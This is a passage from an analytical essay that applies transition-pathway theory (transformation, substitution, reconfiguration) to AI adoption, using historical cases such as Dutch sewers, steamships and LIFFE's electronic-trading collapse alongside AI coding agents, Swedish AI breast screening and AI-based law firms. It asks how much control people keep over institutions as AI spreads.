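A poor counting method could still have hidden the spread of AI agents. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million code repositories for the agents' work. Most studies look for the accounts under which agents submit changes. For Claude Code, this method found only 28,154 of the 850,157 changes that the researchers found by also searching the messages attached to changes. With an undercount that large, an analyst would measure a true share of 30% as about 1% and wrongly conclude that the innovation was still confined to its niche.

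The result changes again if the analyst measures responsibility. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for August 2026, in which Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's research and development work but led only 26% of it. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

The answer changes most if the analyst measures what firms get out of AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared software firms that adopted AI at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms up to March 2026. Agents increased the number of lines of code firms wrote by 30%, but the number of issues and projects they completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Total employment did not change significantly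 either. The main obstacle was code review, which took longer, and more code was sent back for revision.

Other evidence suggests that the gains are lost between writing code and finishing a product. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted while review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. Atlassian, another maker of developer tools, found that the share of developers who report saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Developers' estimates of their own time are unreliable, so this drop is weaker evidence than the records Chen and Stratton used.

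These results are compatible with a transition that is well under way, because a new component can spread widely before anyone rearranges the work around it. Electric motors supplied 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 25% in 1909, but Ford's new system of production did not come into full use until 1920.

Landscape pressure on software firms is harder to establish. The analyst has already counted the rapid progress of AI under performance, so she needs separate evidence of pressure, such as customers leaving for cheaper rivals or investors demanding lower costs. If she counts AI progress again as pressure, any institution with good AI tools will appear both ready and under strong pressure, and the table will indicate substitution every time.

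Reconfiguration probably fits software firms best at present. The incumbents are adopting AI themselves, so it is symbiotic for them, and it has begun to change how they organise their work. At Anthropic, for example, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. Substitution better describes the direction for the people who write code, at least at the leading AI companies. Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing code entirely and review the AI's code instead.

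### The benefits agency

Public data on AI in government ends in 2025 at the latest and covers governments as a whole, so it is only a rough guide to what benefits agencies were doing in 2026.

The most widely used source is a European Commission observatory that collects cases of AI in public bodies. *AI-augmented government transformation* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, 2025) reports that 40% of the observatory's 1,295 cases were operational. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* uses a later count of nearly 1,500 cases, of which 58% were still planned, in development or on trial. A similar database for Latin America and the Caribbean puts the implemented share at 70%, but it relies on public information, which seldom covers plans and trials.

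These percentages count projects rather than measure market share, so a chatbot that gives out an office's opening hours counts as much as a system that drafts every decision. They also miss some of the most established uses. The OECD suspects that older, narrow kinds of AI have become so ordinary that officials no longer report them.

On the other indicators, AI in government looks unready. It has political backing, and national strategies for it are now common, but the OECD finds that they offer little concrete guidance. Costs are high or uncertain, and few agencies can show what benefits their spending produced. In Britain, 70% of government bodies named a lack of skills as a barrier, and contractors with those skills can cost three to four times as much as government employees. Most agencies still use older kinds of AI, so there is little sign of a dominant design built around newer models.

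A typical benefits agency would therefore face moderate budget pressure and have no innovation ready to replace its caseworkers. In the table, this combination corresponds to the transformation pathway.

The invented agency is well ahead of that, and its place on the table depends heavily on the measure:

- The model writes 100% of the drafts.
- The draft determines the outcome in about 90% of claims, by the earlier estimate.
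- Caseworkers formally make 100% of the decisions, so AI's share is zero.
- The agency has no competitors, so AI has no market share at all in the usual sense.

The share of claims in which the AI's draft determines the outcome is the most informative measure of human control, though also the hardest to obtain. By that measure, AI is deeply established in the agency, although an analyst who looked only at formal decisions would conclude that it had not left its niche. The agency now has far fewer caseworkers, and they mostly review drafts. This change in its basic structure points to reconfiguration.

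The 5% mark is less useful for a single agency than for the whole field. Adoption can begin to sustain itself among many independent buyers because early adopters can influence later ones. But a director can take an agency from 5% to 100% adoption, or back to zero, with one memo. Across the field, the analyst can ask how many comparable agencies have adopted the system and whether others are copying them.

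### Deciding which level AI belongs to

The same AI tool can belong to different levels in different institutions. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied who uses Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses it, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use there, so Codex is part of the company's established way of working. Adoption is lower and more uneven in other organisations, where a single team trying it out may be a niche. If a small software firm banned the tool but still lost contracts to rivals that use it, AI would be a landscape pressure on that firm.

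Budgets can have the same effect as competition. Suppose a finance ministry assumes that AI will save every agency 10% of its costs, and cuts agency budgets in advance. An agency that has never used AI would then have to cut staff to meet its smaller budget.

To choose the level, an analyst can take each use of AI separately and ask whether anyone in the institution could change or stop it in the short run. If nobody could, it is part of the landscape. If somebody could, the next question is how much of the work would have to change without it. According to Herrera, a technology has become infrastructure when others organise their practices around it, people need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. A use of AI that meets these conditions belongs to the established system, while one that people could switch off with little disruption is still in a niche.

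The answers depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. The finance ministry's cut is a landscape pressure when only the agency is being studied, but in a study of the whole welfare state, the ministry is one of the incumbents and could reverse the cut.

A wrong choice usually shows up as a mismatch between the analysis and events:

- If the analyst has placed AI in a niche and the work stops when a trial ends, AI was already part of the established system.
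- If she has placed it in the landscape, but a similar agency with the same budget and access to the same tools has kept its caseworkers, somebody probably had a choice. Officials have an interest in describing their own decisions as inevitable.
- If she finds hardly any AI in an institution that is losing staff and work because of AI elsewhere, she has looked for a niche and missed the landscape.

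Treating an embedded system as a separate tool can also lead to the wrong remedy. In the Dutch child benefit scandal, the authorities falsely accused many citizens of fraud. Tangi and colleagues argue that reviews of such cases often focus on improving the algorithm when the organisation's practices also need to change. A better algorithm would do little to help claimants if officials kept treating its output as proof.

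If the level is still uncertain, the analyst can work through the table once for each plausible level. The uncertainty matters only if this leads to different pathways. In that case, she should report each pathway and the fact that would decide between them, such as whether the agency could still process claims after a month without the model.

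## Transformation, in which incumbents adapt and stay

The people who run an institution are more likely to keep directing it under transformation than under any other pathway, because the new system grows out of the old one. A typical benefits agency seems to be on this pathway.

Incumbents rarely start this process. According to Geels and Schot, insiders tend to neglect the harm their system does to others, so outsiders have to point it out. Campaigners can lobby for tougher rules, and scientists or engineers can criticise the system's technical details. Activists and small firms can show that an alternative works, as they did with organic food before supermarkets took it up in the 1990s. For a benefits agency, the outsiders might be a charity that collects wrongful refusals, or a statistician who finds that the model turns down one group of claimants more often than it should.

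### From cesspools to sewers

In the 1850s, Dutch doctors found that infectious diseases were more common where cesspools overflowed and people dumped waste in the streets and canals. They demanded improvements from the city governments, which played the problem down. Officials regarded health as each person's responsibility. They also wanted to keep taxes low for the middle classes, who were among the roughly 15% of the population that could vote. The cities dredged some canals and used steam engines to pump in fresh water.

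The problem got worse in the 1870s and 1880s, when industry drew workers into slums without sanitation. Louis Pasteur's theory of micro-organisms added a causal explanation to the doctors' statistics, and the doctors began working with engineers who could design alternatives. Several cities began to collect excrement in barrels, or suck it into a central reservoir with steam pumps, and sell it as fertiliser. These schemes were too small to solve the problem. The Hague introduced sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam in 1914, roughly 40 and 60 years after the doctors' first complaints.

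By then, cleanliness had become a widely shared value, and democratisation had given city governments a reason to care how workers lived. Geels and Schot credit several causes at once, so we can't tell from their account how much the wider vote contributed. But the cities had known about the link with disease for decades without acting on it.

The early responses show that reacting to criticism is weak evidence that an institution is adapting. Dredging a canal was a real response, but it left the cesspools in place. An agency that answers complaints about its model with a training course may also be leaving the underlying problem unsolved.

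The case partly resembles substitution, because sewers replaced cesspools. Geels and Schot still place it closer to transformation, since people in the cities already knew about bricks, pipes and pumps and had to learn only a few more things, such as how steeply a sewer should slope.

### German and British electricity

We can't know what would have happened if newcomers had built the Dutch sewers, but for electricity we can compare newcomers with incumbents. *The enactment of socio-technical transition pathways* (Geels, Kern and colleagues, 2016) follows Germany and Britain from 1990 to 2014. It divides each country's history into three periods and uses energy statistics, earlier research, government reports and newspapers to trace who built renewable power and under what rules. Both countries saw themselves as leaders in low-carbon electricity and had access to similar technologies.

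| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | Households, farmers, cooperatives and municipal utilities | Large utilities, project developers and other companies |
| What they mostly built | Small onshore wind projects, solar panels, biogas plants | Large wind farms on land and at sea, landfill gas, coal plants converted to biomass |
| Main rules | A guaranteed price for renewable electricity | Auctions, then tradable certificates |
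| Renewable share, 1990 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Renewable share, 2014 | 26.2% | 19.1% |
| Pathway | Substitution | Transformation |

German law opened the market to newcomers. The 1990 act that made utilities buy renewable electricity did not apply to installations in which a public utility held more than 25%. A second act, in 2000, guaranteed payments for 20 years. The utilities challenged the first act in court and lost. By 2010, households owned 51.5% of wind capacity and 39.3% of solar capacity, and farmers owned 71.5% of biogas capacity. The four big utilities owned 2.1% of wind capacity and 0.2% of solar capacity.

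In Britain, the rules favoured large companies without naming them. From 1990, companies bid for contracts to supply renewable electricity, and the lowest bids won. Bidding took capital and financial expertise that small newcomers lacked. Many winners bid too low to build their projects, and developers completed only 30% of the projects. From 2002, utilities had to supply a rising share of renewable electricity, buy certificates from somebody who did, or pay a penalty. The certificates' future value was uncertain, a risk that utilities could bear more easily than farmers. In 2004, farmers and cooperatives owned 1.5% of British wind capacity.

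British incumbents did little until policy became stronger. Renewables supplied 3.0% of electricity in 2002 and 5.8% in 2008. That year, parliament committed the country to an 80% cut in greenhouse gases by 2050, and in 2009 the government began to give more certificates to less mature technologies such as offshore wind. Under these stronger policies, incumbents raised the renewable share by about 2.2 percentage points a year over the next few years. This was about as fast as in Germany, where newcomers raised it by about 2.1 points a year between 2009 and 2014.

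This result changes how an analyst should read the decision table. In the original typology, transformation happens when the innovation is not ready. But wind and solar power were about equally ready in Germany and Britain, so readiness can't explain why the two countries followed different pathways. Geels and colleagues attribute the difference to the actors and the rules, and they now allow for incumbents adopting a radical innovation themselves. An analyst who finds that an AI system is ready should therefore check who may use it, and on what terms, before ruling out transformation.

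The same rules might have worked differently elsewhere. Germany had well-organised citizens' groups, a Green party in government from 1998 to 2005, and manufacturers who stood to gain from building turbines. British ministers preferred market instruments and dealt mostly with established companies. The comparison is also a weak test of the revised typology, because it covers only two countries and Geels and colleagues used the same two cases to illustrate their revision.

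Since 2014, German rules have shifted in favour of the incumbents. Wesche and Hendriks report that auctions replaced guaranteed prices from 2017 and that the government encouraged offshore wind, both of which suited big companies. In Britain, a new government cut support for onshore wind, solar and biomass in July 2015, and Geels and colleagues expected the utilities' efforts to weaken as a result. Renewables still grew in both countries. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024, and renewables supplied about half of its electricity that year, according to government statistics. In Germany, their share had passed half in 2023.

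### How deep the change goes

Incumbents can stay in place while changing a little or a great deal. Geels and colleagues distinguish three depths of reorientation, each harder to reach than the one before:

1. Search routines and standard procedures.
2. Technical capabilities and the organisation's position in its market.
3. Beliefs, identity, mission and business model.

Firms usually hedge first, then diversify, and only then commit fully. British utilities got as far as diversifying. They learned to build offshore wind farms, but they kept their gas plants and expected large power stations to remain at the centre of the system.

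The big German utilities had mostly ignored renewables at home and began to question their mission only when they were in trouble. Their share prices fell by 60–70% between 2008 and 2013, and the head of one of them, EnBW, wrote in its 2012 annual report of a "paradigm shift" that called the traditional business model into question. Another, Vattenfall, put its German lignite business up for sale in 2015, according to Wesche and Hendriks. The deepest rethinking therefore came in the country where incumbents had done the least to steer the transition, so deep change in an organisation may be a sign that it has already lost control of events.

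In a benefits agency, requiring caseworkers to read the medical report before opening the model's draft would be a change of routine. Hiring people who can test the model, and replace it if necessary, would be a change of capability. At the third depth, the agency might come to see itself as a body that keeps spending within a forecast rather than one that decides claims. This would be a thorough adaptation, but it would probably leave claimants worse off.

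### What steering seems to require

Four conditions stand out from these cases. The list is an inference, and neither study tests it.

Outsiders have to press incumbents to change, and keep pressing for a long time. The British record before and after 2008 suggests that policy also has to be strong and credible enough that incumbents can't wait it out. Incumbents need money and expertise too, and Wesche and Hendriks note that established firms can speed up a transition when they commit their large resources to it. It also helps if the innovation fits skills that incumbents already have, as sewers and large wind farms did.

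This last condition has a drawback, because incumbents tend to choose the version of an innovation that disturbs them least. Wesche and Hendriks observe that the green innovations now spreading fastest are mostly technologies that fit into existing systems, such as electric cars, while car sharing has stayed small. An agency that is free to choose will probably choose a model that drafts letters on its existing platform over one that helps claimants contest decisions.

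The speed of AI development is a further difficulty. Dutch cities took 40 years to start building sewers, and British utilities did little for most of two decades. If incumbents respond to AI that slowly, the alternative could mature before they have adapted.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening in Sweden is a favourable case, because incumbents brought in AI themselves and tested it properly. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1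 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, and radiologists were instructed to look at the marks only after reading the images without them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that mammography screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard reading, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports an interim 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, which the full trial confirmed.

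The trial meets most of the four conditions:

- Pressure came from a shortage of staff more than from critics. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading, which several countries can hardly sustain. New guidelines that extend screening to younger and older women will add to the work, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.
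- Policy helped mainly by providing a national screening programme in which to run the trial, and some of the money for it. This is the weakest match, since nothing like the British climate targets pushed the radiologists.
- The resources were modest. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, calls adoption "a rather low bar" because hospitals only have to connect the software to their existing systems. Many Swedish regions have already begun.
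- The innovation fits existing skills, since radiologists still read every image.

Transformation seems to fit the profession, since AI adds to what radiologists already do. But about 92% of the examinations in the AI group no longer had a second reader to check the first. An analyst who considers double reading part of the basic structure of screening could reasonably call this reconfiguration.

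### Are the radiologists still in charge?

The four questions about control give a fairly reassuring answer for the trial itself and a less certain one for the years after it.

*Who sets the aims?* In the trial, people decided which scores required a second reader. A health service that wanted more caution could also send examinations that scored 9 to two radiologists, which would add roughly a tenth more readings. But the vendor calibrates the scores and keeps the code secret. If a health service tested each software update on its own past images and had refused at least one, that would be good evidence of control.

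*Who can reverse a decision?* The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9%, overruling the flag about 400 times. They also recalled 169 women because of reported symptoms. Radiologists who merely approved the software's output would not have done either. But a high rate of disagreement can mean that radiologists are dismissing good advice, so the analyst needs to know how many of the women they did not recall were later diagnosed with cancer.

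It is harder to tell whether radiologists would catch a cancer that the software had scored as low risk. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert with high-risk images and less prone to false alarms with low-risk ones, but this influence does harm when the score is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which ten British screening readers found a median of 71% of cancers that the software had missed when they read alone, but only 39% with AI prompts. In another experiment, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers did far worse.

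Both experiments contained many more errors than a screening service would meet. The Swedish trial found more cancers overall, so any such losses there were smaller than the gains. Such losses still matter where one radiologist reads alone. A service could measure them by slipping old images of cancers that the software had missed into the daily list and counting how many the radiologists find.

The work could continue without AI only if the service has kept its radiologists and given them other work, rather than letting their posts lapse. When the software failed on 342 examinations, those examinations went back to standard reading, but doing the same for the whole service would mean about 80% more readings.

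They would also need to have kept their skills. Before each session in the trial, radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read with AI or without it, so everyone kept practising unaided. Routine use has no such arrangement. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez warns that this before-and-after comparison covered a few months and that the drop may have other explanations. He proposes that hospitals track how often doctors overrule AI and how well they do without it, though nobody has yet shown that tracking these would make patients safer. Keeping some sessions free of AI would let hospitals measure unaided performance and let doctors practise.

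The screening service still depends on people, because it needs a radiologist for every examination and it needs women to attend. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part in the trial. But Lund University points out that a woman at a screening appointment notices no difference when AI is in use, so she has little occasion to object. If a health service later let the software clear low-risk images on its own, it would depend far less on radiologists, and few patients would know about the change.

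### Whom incumbents steer for

Radiologists can be in charge of screening without serving patients well, and the other cases give some reason to worry that this could happen. Dutch city governments fully controlled waste disposal in the 1850s and ran it for the minority who could vote. Geels and colleagues argue that British energy policy suited the utilities. People living near proposed wind farms complained that developers hardly consulted them, and the share of proposals that won planning approval fell from 73% in 2007 to 50% in 2012. In Germany, industry obtained exemptions from the surcharge that paid for renewables, and households paid more.

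Interests are better aligned in screening, since radiologists and patients both want to find cancers early, but they could still diverge. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues expect radiologists to spend the time they save on more complex work with patients, but a health service short of money may prefer to employ fewer radiologists.

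In each of these cases, incumbents served the people who could make trouble for them. Dutch workers got sewers after they became harder to ignore. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, AI will make most people easier to ignore, and this could happen on the transformation pathway while every incumbent stays in place. A benefits agency that automates its casework to satisfy the finance ministry may be steering very competently. An analyst could check whether it also steers for claimants by following a few dozen complaints through the agency to see whether any of them led somebody to change the model, the guidance or the rules.

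## Substitution, in which newcomers replace incumbents

On the substitution pathway, outsiders replace the incumbents who run the established system. The outsiders spend years developing a radical innovation in niches, while the incumbents pay it little attention because they expect small improvements to solve their problems. Then a shock or a long build-up of pressure opens the mainstream market to the innovation. The incumbents defend themselves, often by making the old technology much better, but they still lose. Infrastructure, regulation and working habits adjust afterwards. Geels and Schot note that this pathway often brings down incumbent firms, which is why business scholars have studied it so closely.

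### From sail to steam

In the early nineteenth century, a sailing ship took about seven weeks to cross the Atlantic, give or take a month. Steam engines burned too much coal for long voyages, so steamboats worked on rivers and canals, or as tugs, which made sailing ships more useful by towing them in and out of port.

In 1838, the British government began paying steamship companies to carry mail across the oceans. Steamers cost more than sailing ships, but they were faster and arrived on time, which mattered to officials who ran an empire by letter. The subsidy gave shipbuilders a market while they learned to build better steamers. Over the next few decades, they replaced paddle wheels with screw propellers and wooden hulls with iron ones, and built engines that burned less coal.

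Famine in Ireland and the revolutions of 1848 then helped drive more than two million Europeans to America within ten years. Most early emigrants went by sail because it was cheap, but steamers carried 45% of emigrants in 1863 and 81% in 1866. The Suez Canal gave steam another advantage when it opened in 1869, because sailing ships could not use it and still had to go round Africa to reach India and China.

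Steamships made up 4.7% of British tonnage in 1850, 16.6% in 1869 and 51% in 1883. Geels and Schot date the replacement to between 1870 and 1890. By their 5% indicator, a shipowner had about thirty years' warning, but he had good reasons to ignore it, since trade was booming in the 1850s and sailing ships were better than ever.

Owners of sailing ships responded to steam with bigger hulls, more masts, and machinery that cut crews to about 30% of their usual size. They also moved into cargoes such as wool, wheat and guano, for which low cost mattered more than speed. These measures kept sail important for more than a decade after 1870. One of the last of these ships was the Thomas W. Lawson, a giant steel schooner from 1902. It was fast but so unstable that it capsized at anchor in a gale five years later.

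Researchers call a burst of improvement in a threatened technology the sailing ship effect. An analyst could easily mistake it for a sign that the incumbent is doing well. If a human-run institution becomes faster and cheaper soon after an AI-based rival appears, the analyst should check whether the institution is also winning back the work it has lost.

### Whose rules the newcomer wins under

Geels and colleagues distinguish two forms of substitution, using terms from the innovation researchers Adrian Smith and Rob Raven. In fit-and-conform, the newcomer wins under the existing rules because its product is better or cheaper. In stretch-and-transform, people change the rules to suit the newcomer, usually after a political fight. Steam looks mostly like fit-and-conform, although a subsidy had sheltered it. Germany's guaranteed price for renewable electricity is an example of stretch-and-transform.

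A transition can switch from one form to the other. Newcomers who have grown strong under the old rules may lobby for better ones, as the supporters of British offshore wind did. Incumbents may fight back until the government withdraws the newcomers' special treatment. They may also buy the newcomers, as big car makers did with some small electric-vehicle firms in the 1990s, and the transition then becomes a transformation.

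Geels and colleagues do not discuss what these forms mean for public control, but some implications seem to follow. Under fit-and-conform, regulators and courts keep their powers, and the newcomer has to satisfy them. However, nobody needs the public's permission, so a large change can happen without a vote or a debate. Rules written for people may also have little effect on software. For instance, if a law requires a named officer to sign every benefits decision, that officer could still sign 120 of the software's decisions a day with little review.

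Stretch-and-transform requires lawmakers to act, which gives opponents a chance to be heard. Once in place, the new rules protect the newcomer and make the change harder to reverse. The public therefore has more say while the change is happening, but possibly less afterwards. A switch from fit-and-conform to stretch-and-transform deserves particular attention, because by then the newcomer has customers and money to lobby with.

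### How London lost the Bund

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. In the 1990s, two exchanges competed for trading in Europe's busiest bond futures contract, which was for the Bund, the ten-year German government bond. At the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE), traders made deals in a pit by shouting and using hand signals, a method called open outcry. At the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt, renamed Eurex in June 1998, a computer matched orders that members entered at terminals.

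Electronic trading had its own niches. Exchanges with trading floors used it after hours. New exchanges preferred it because a trader at a screen can switch to another contract when one is quiet. Sarkar and Tozzi (1998), in *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges*, report that electronic systems handled 7% of the world's futures trading in 1989 and 18% in 1996. DTB's share of Bund trading rose from 19% in 1991 to about 42% in 1997. DTB charged $0.66 to buy and sell one contract, while LIFFE charged about $1.50.

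Even so, Sarkar and Tozzi, whose article the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in January 1998, did not expect screens to match floor traders' skill with large and complex trades any time soon. LIFFE's board had been more confident still. In July 1997, it called open outcry "the fairest and most efficient" system, according to Hulse (1998), in *The end of Liffe as we know it*. Hulse and The Independent reported what happened to its share of Bund trading over the following year:

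| Date | LIFFE's share |
|---|---|
| Summer 1997 | about 70% |
| January 1998 | 43.5% |
| February 1998 | 39% |
| March 1998 | about 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| July 1998 | about 3% |

The July figure comes from a typical day, when LIFFE traded 8,000 contracts and Frankfurt traded 238,000. FIA's *Liffe story* (2024), a retrospective from the futures industry's trade body, dates the collapse to before the end of 1997, but the figures published at the time are more reliable.

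Traders probably moved this fast because they wanted to be where other traders were, because they could buy and sell quickly there. Once enough of them had moved, the rest had to follow. A better product does not fully explain the speed. Breedon and Holland (1998), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that variable trading costs were similar in London and Frankfurt, and that the two markets contributed about equally to setting the price.

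DTB also brought in outsiders. By November 1997, 65 of its 171 members traded from abroad, and most of its recent growth in Bund trading came from new members. The euro, due in January 1999, added urgency because many people in the market expected the exchange that held the Bund contract to win the main euro bond contract too.

LIFFE was late to defend itself. In March 1998, it announced an electronic system that would run alongside the pits from the end of 1999, and The Independent reported that it was cutting its fees. It also cut £44m of spending and 130 jobs, according to The Herald's *Liffe for electronic trading*. In June, 98% of its members voted for the proposed changes. The Independent reported that floor traders marked the expiry of the June Bund contract that month with a minute's silence.

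LIFFE's ownership structure probably slowed its response. The exchange belonged to its members, whose shares gave them the right to trade on the floor. Sarkar and Tozzi note that trader members at such exchanges often opposed automation, and that the Chicago Board of Trade promised full members 70% of the profits from its electronic system. Trader members had a formal say over whether to automate their own work, but this did not save their jobs. Their experience supports the gradual disempowerment argument's claim that organisations which hold out get outcompeted, at least where customers can go elsewhere.

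### What traders, exchanges and regulators kept

Floor traders lost the most. Many had earned £150,000 a year or more, often for a skill that was useless anywhere else. One told Hulse that, at a guess, a quarter would learn to trade on screen, a quarter would go back to driving cabs, a quarter would be unemployed and a quarter would retire. In October 1999, LIFFE announced that it would close the pits for short-term interest-rate futures earlier than most traders had expected. The closure affected about 50 traders and 40 support staff, according to *Outcry among Liffe traders as Stir pits close* (Garfield, 1999). One self-employed trader complained to The Independent that LIFFE had not consulted them. The last commodity traders left in November 2000.

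LIFFE itself did much better. It went from a profit of £57m in 1997 to a loss of £64m in 1998, but then built an electronic system within months and sold the technology as far away as Chicago and Tokyo. It also won most of the trading in Euribor futures, which are contracts on short-term euro interest rates. While LIFFE was still trading these in its pits, Eurex offered free electronic trading in them and attracted only about 12% of the business. This suggests again that an established crowd of traders mattered more than the technology. In 2002, Euronext, a European exchange group, bought LIFFE for £555m.

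The Bund market therefore went through a substitution, while LIFFE itself went through something closer to a transformation, surviving by closing its trading floor.

Regulators kept some powers and came to depend on other parties for the rest. In 1996, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, let DTB put terminals in its members' American offices without registering as an American exchange. The CFTC's *Concept Release on the Placement of a Foreign Board of Trade's Computer* (1998) lists the conditions. Members had to open their books and premises to inspection, only registered brokers could trade for customers, and DTB had to report each quarter how much of its trading came from the United States.

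American law barred the CFTC from governing a foreign exchange's own rules, so it relied on German supervisors for those. But it could still restrict access to the exchange, and in June 1998 its staff stopped most new Eurex terminals until the agency had written rules for them, though it later began processing requests again, according to CFTC (2006). Sarkar and Tozzi judged that electronic trading also helped regulators, because the computer records every trade accurately and in detail, which makes trading easier to police.

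### AI-based law firms

Law has some of the clearest examples of AI-based newcomers that compete with professional firms. The English solicitors' regulator approved an AI-based law firm in June 2025, and a year later the firm won in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Several others have appeared since:

- A commercial firm took on more than 150 clients in its first six months and also uses AI to run the practice, as Rose (2026) reports in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*.
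- Conclusive Legal, which offers litigation at fixed prices and describes itself as "human first", opened in November 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).
- A European firm whose AI agents do most of the preparation for its legal work plans to apply next year for an English licence of a kind that allows non-lawyers to own law firms. Hilborne (2026) describes it in *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*.
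- Norm Ai, a New York company with its own law firm, reached a valuation of $1.2 billion in July 2026, according to Thomson (2026), in *Norm Ai’s $1.2B Legal AI Gambit*.

These firms have wealthy backers, but a few hundred clients are far below 5% of a market with thousands of law firms. The firms' design is also unsettled. In December 2026, Cox (2026) was still asking in the headline of *Rise of the machines* what exactly an AI-native law firm is. On this evidence, AI-based law firms are still in their niches, and it is too early to say that a substitution is under way.

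Established law firms can buy similar AI tools, which is one reason to expect something other than substitution in law, as researchers now do for most transitions. But these firms may have a problem like LIFFE's. Their partners own them and profit from the hours junior lawyers bill, so a tool that does ten hours' work in ten minutes threatens the partners' income. A newcomer that charges a fixed price gains from every hour it saves.

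So far, the English newcomers look like a case of fit-and-conform. They have sought approval from the existing regulator, which can fine or close a firm that breaks its rules. A campaign to let software give legal advice with no solicitor responsible for it would suggest a switch to stretch-and-transform.

Public services are harder to displace in this way, because a claimant cannot take her disability claim to a rival agency. Suppose parliament changed the statute to let licensed companies decide claims for a fee, and one company did this almost entirely with AI. This would be stretch-and-transform, because the statute had to change first, and charities, unions and claimants could oppose the bill. After a few years, the agency might have too few caseworkers to take the claims back, and the company would have a say in how ministers wrote the next rules.

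### Whether anyone can stop a visible change

Substitution may seem too visible and contested to count as gradual disempowerment. Newspapers followed LIFFE's losses month by month, and its traders protested when the pits closed. A proposal to hand benefits decisions to a company would attract far more attention than a software update at the agency.

But at LIFFE, the people who noticed could do little about it. Floor traders could not make customers stay, and the customers left one by one, each for sensible reasons. Most of the Bund trading had already gone by the time the members voted. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that people will fail to notice their loss of influence. The objection is stronger for a public agency, where replacement needs a law that opponents can block, than for a business whose customers can leave. The early years of a substitution are also easy to miss, as they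 were with steam.

A better objection, which the historical cases support, is that substitution first moves control from one group of people to another. Around 1800, many captains owned their ships and decided which port to try next. By 1900, managers in a central office sent them instructions by telegraph. Electronic trading took influence from pit traders and gave some of it to Frankfurt, to traders at screens, and to the banks that employed them. A caption in Evans's *There's Liffe, but not as they knew it* attributes the change to the pit traders' independence from their employers. If AI-based law firms win, what the partners of older firms lose will go to other people, the new firms' founders and investors.

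This answers the worry about disempowerment only if the winners continue to need many people, as steamship companies did. Shipping carried about 20 million tons of goods in 1840 and 140 million in 1887, and owners needed the cooperation of the stokers, riveters and dockers employed in the new system.

Futures exchanges went the other way. In a later CFTC study of eight American futures markets, described by Gizmodo, automated trading made up 91% of trading in currencies and more than two thirds in livestock. People still choose the strategies and own the money, so they have not lost control of these markets, but far fewer of them take part in each trade. The move to screens in the 1990s made this possible because programs could send orders to a computer but could not take part in the shouted trading of the pits. When LIFFE's members voted on how people would trade, they also helped to remove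 an obstacle to automated trading.

An analyst should therefore ask the four questions about control of both the incumbent and the newcomer, and ask how many people could stop the newcomer's work by refusing to do it. If a firm with 300 lawyers loses all its clients to a firm with ten, control has passed from one group of people to another, but 290 fewer lawyers can now refuse an improper instruction. The firm with ten may in turn face competition from a firm with two.

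## Reconfiguration, in which added parts change how the institution works

In the reconfiguration pathway, the people who run an institution adopt something new to solve a particular problem, such as a backlog of letters. They keep most of their rules and may not intend to change anything else. As they learn what the addition can do, they rearrange some of the work around it, which makes room for further additions. Geels and Schot call this reconfiguration when the changes add up to a new basic architecture, meaning the way the parts of a system fit together. If the architecture stays the same, they call it transformation.

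This pathway is most relevant to systems that rely on many technologies, such as hospitals, farming and retail, where no single invention could replace the whole system. The incumbents survive, while the suppliers of parts compete with each other. Geels and Schot are writing about firms, but caseworkers are in a similar position because they supply a benefits agency with decisions. The agency could survive a reconfiguration and function well even if most of its caseworkers were replaced.

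### How electric motors changed American factories

In American factories of the mid-nineteenth century, a steam engine turned a long line shaft, and belts and pulleys carried its power to the machines. Friction wasted energy, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. These problems got worse in the 1880s and 1890s, when manufacturers installed more single-purpose machine tools. The new tools made parts precise enough to be interchangeable, but workers had to carry more parts by hand between more machines.

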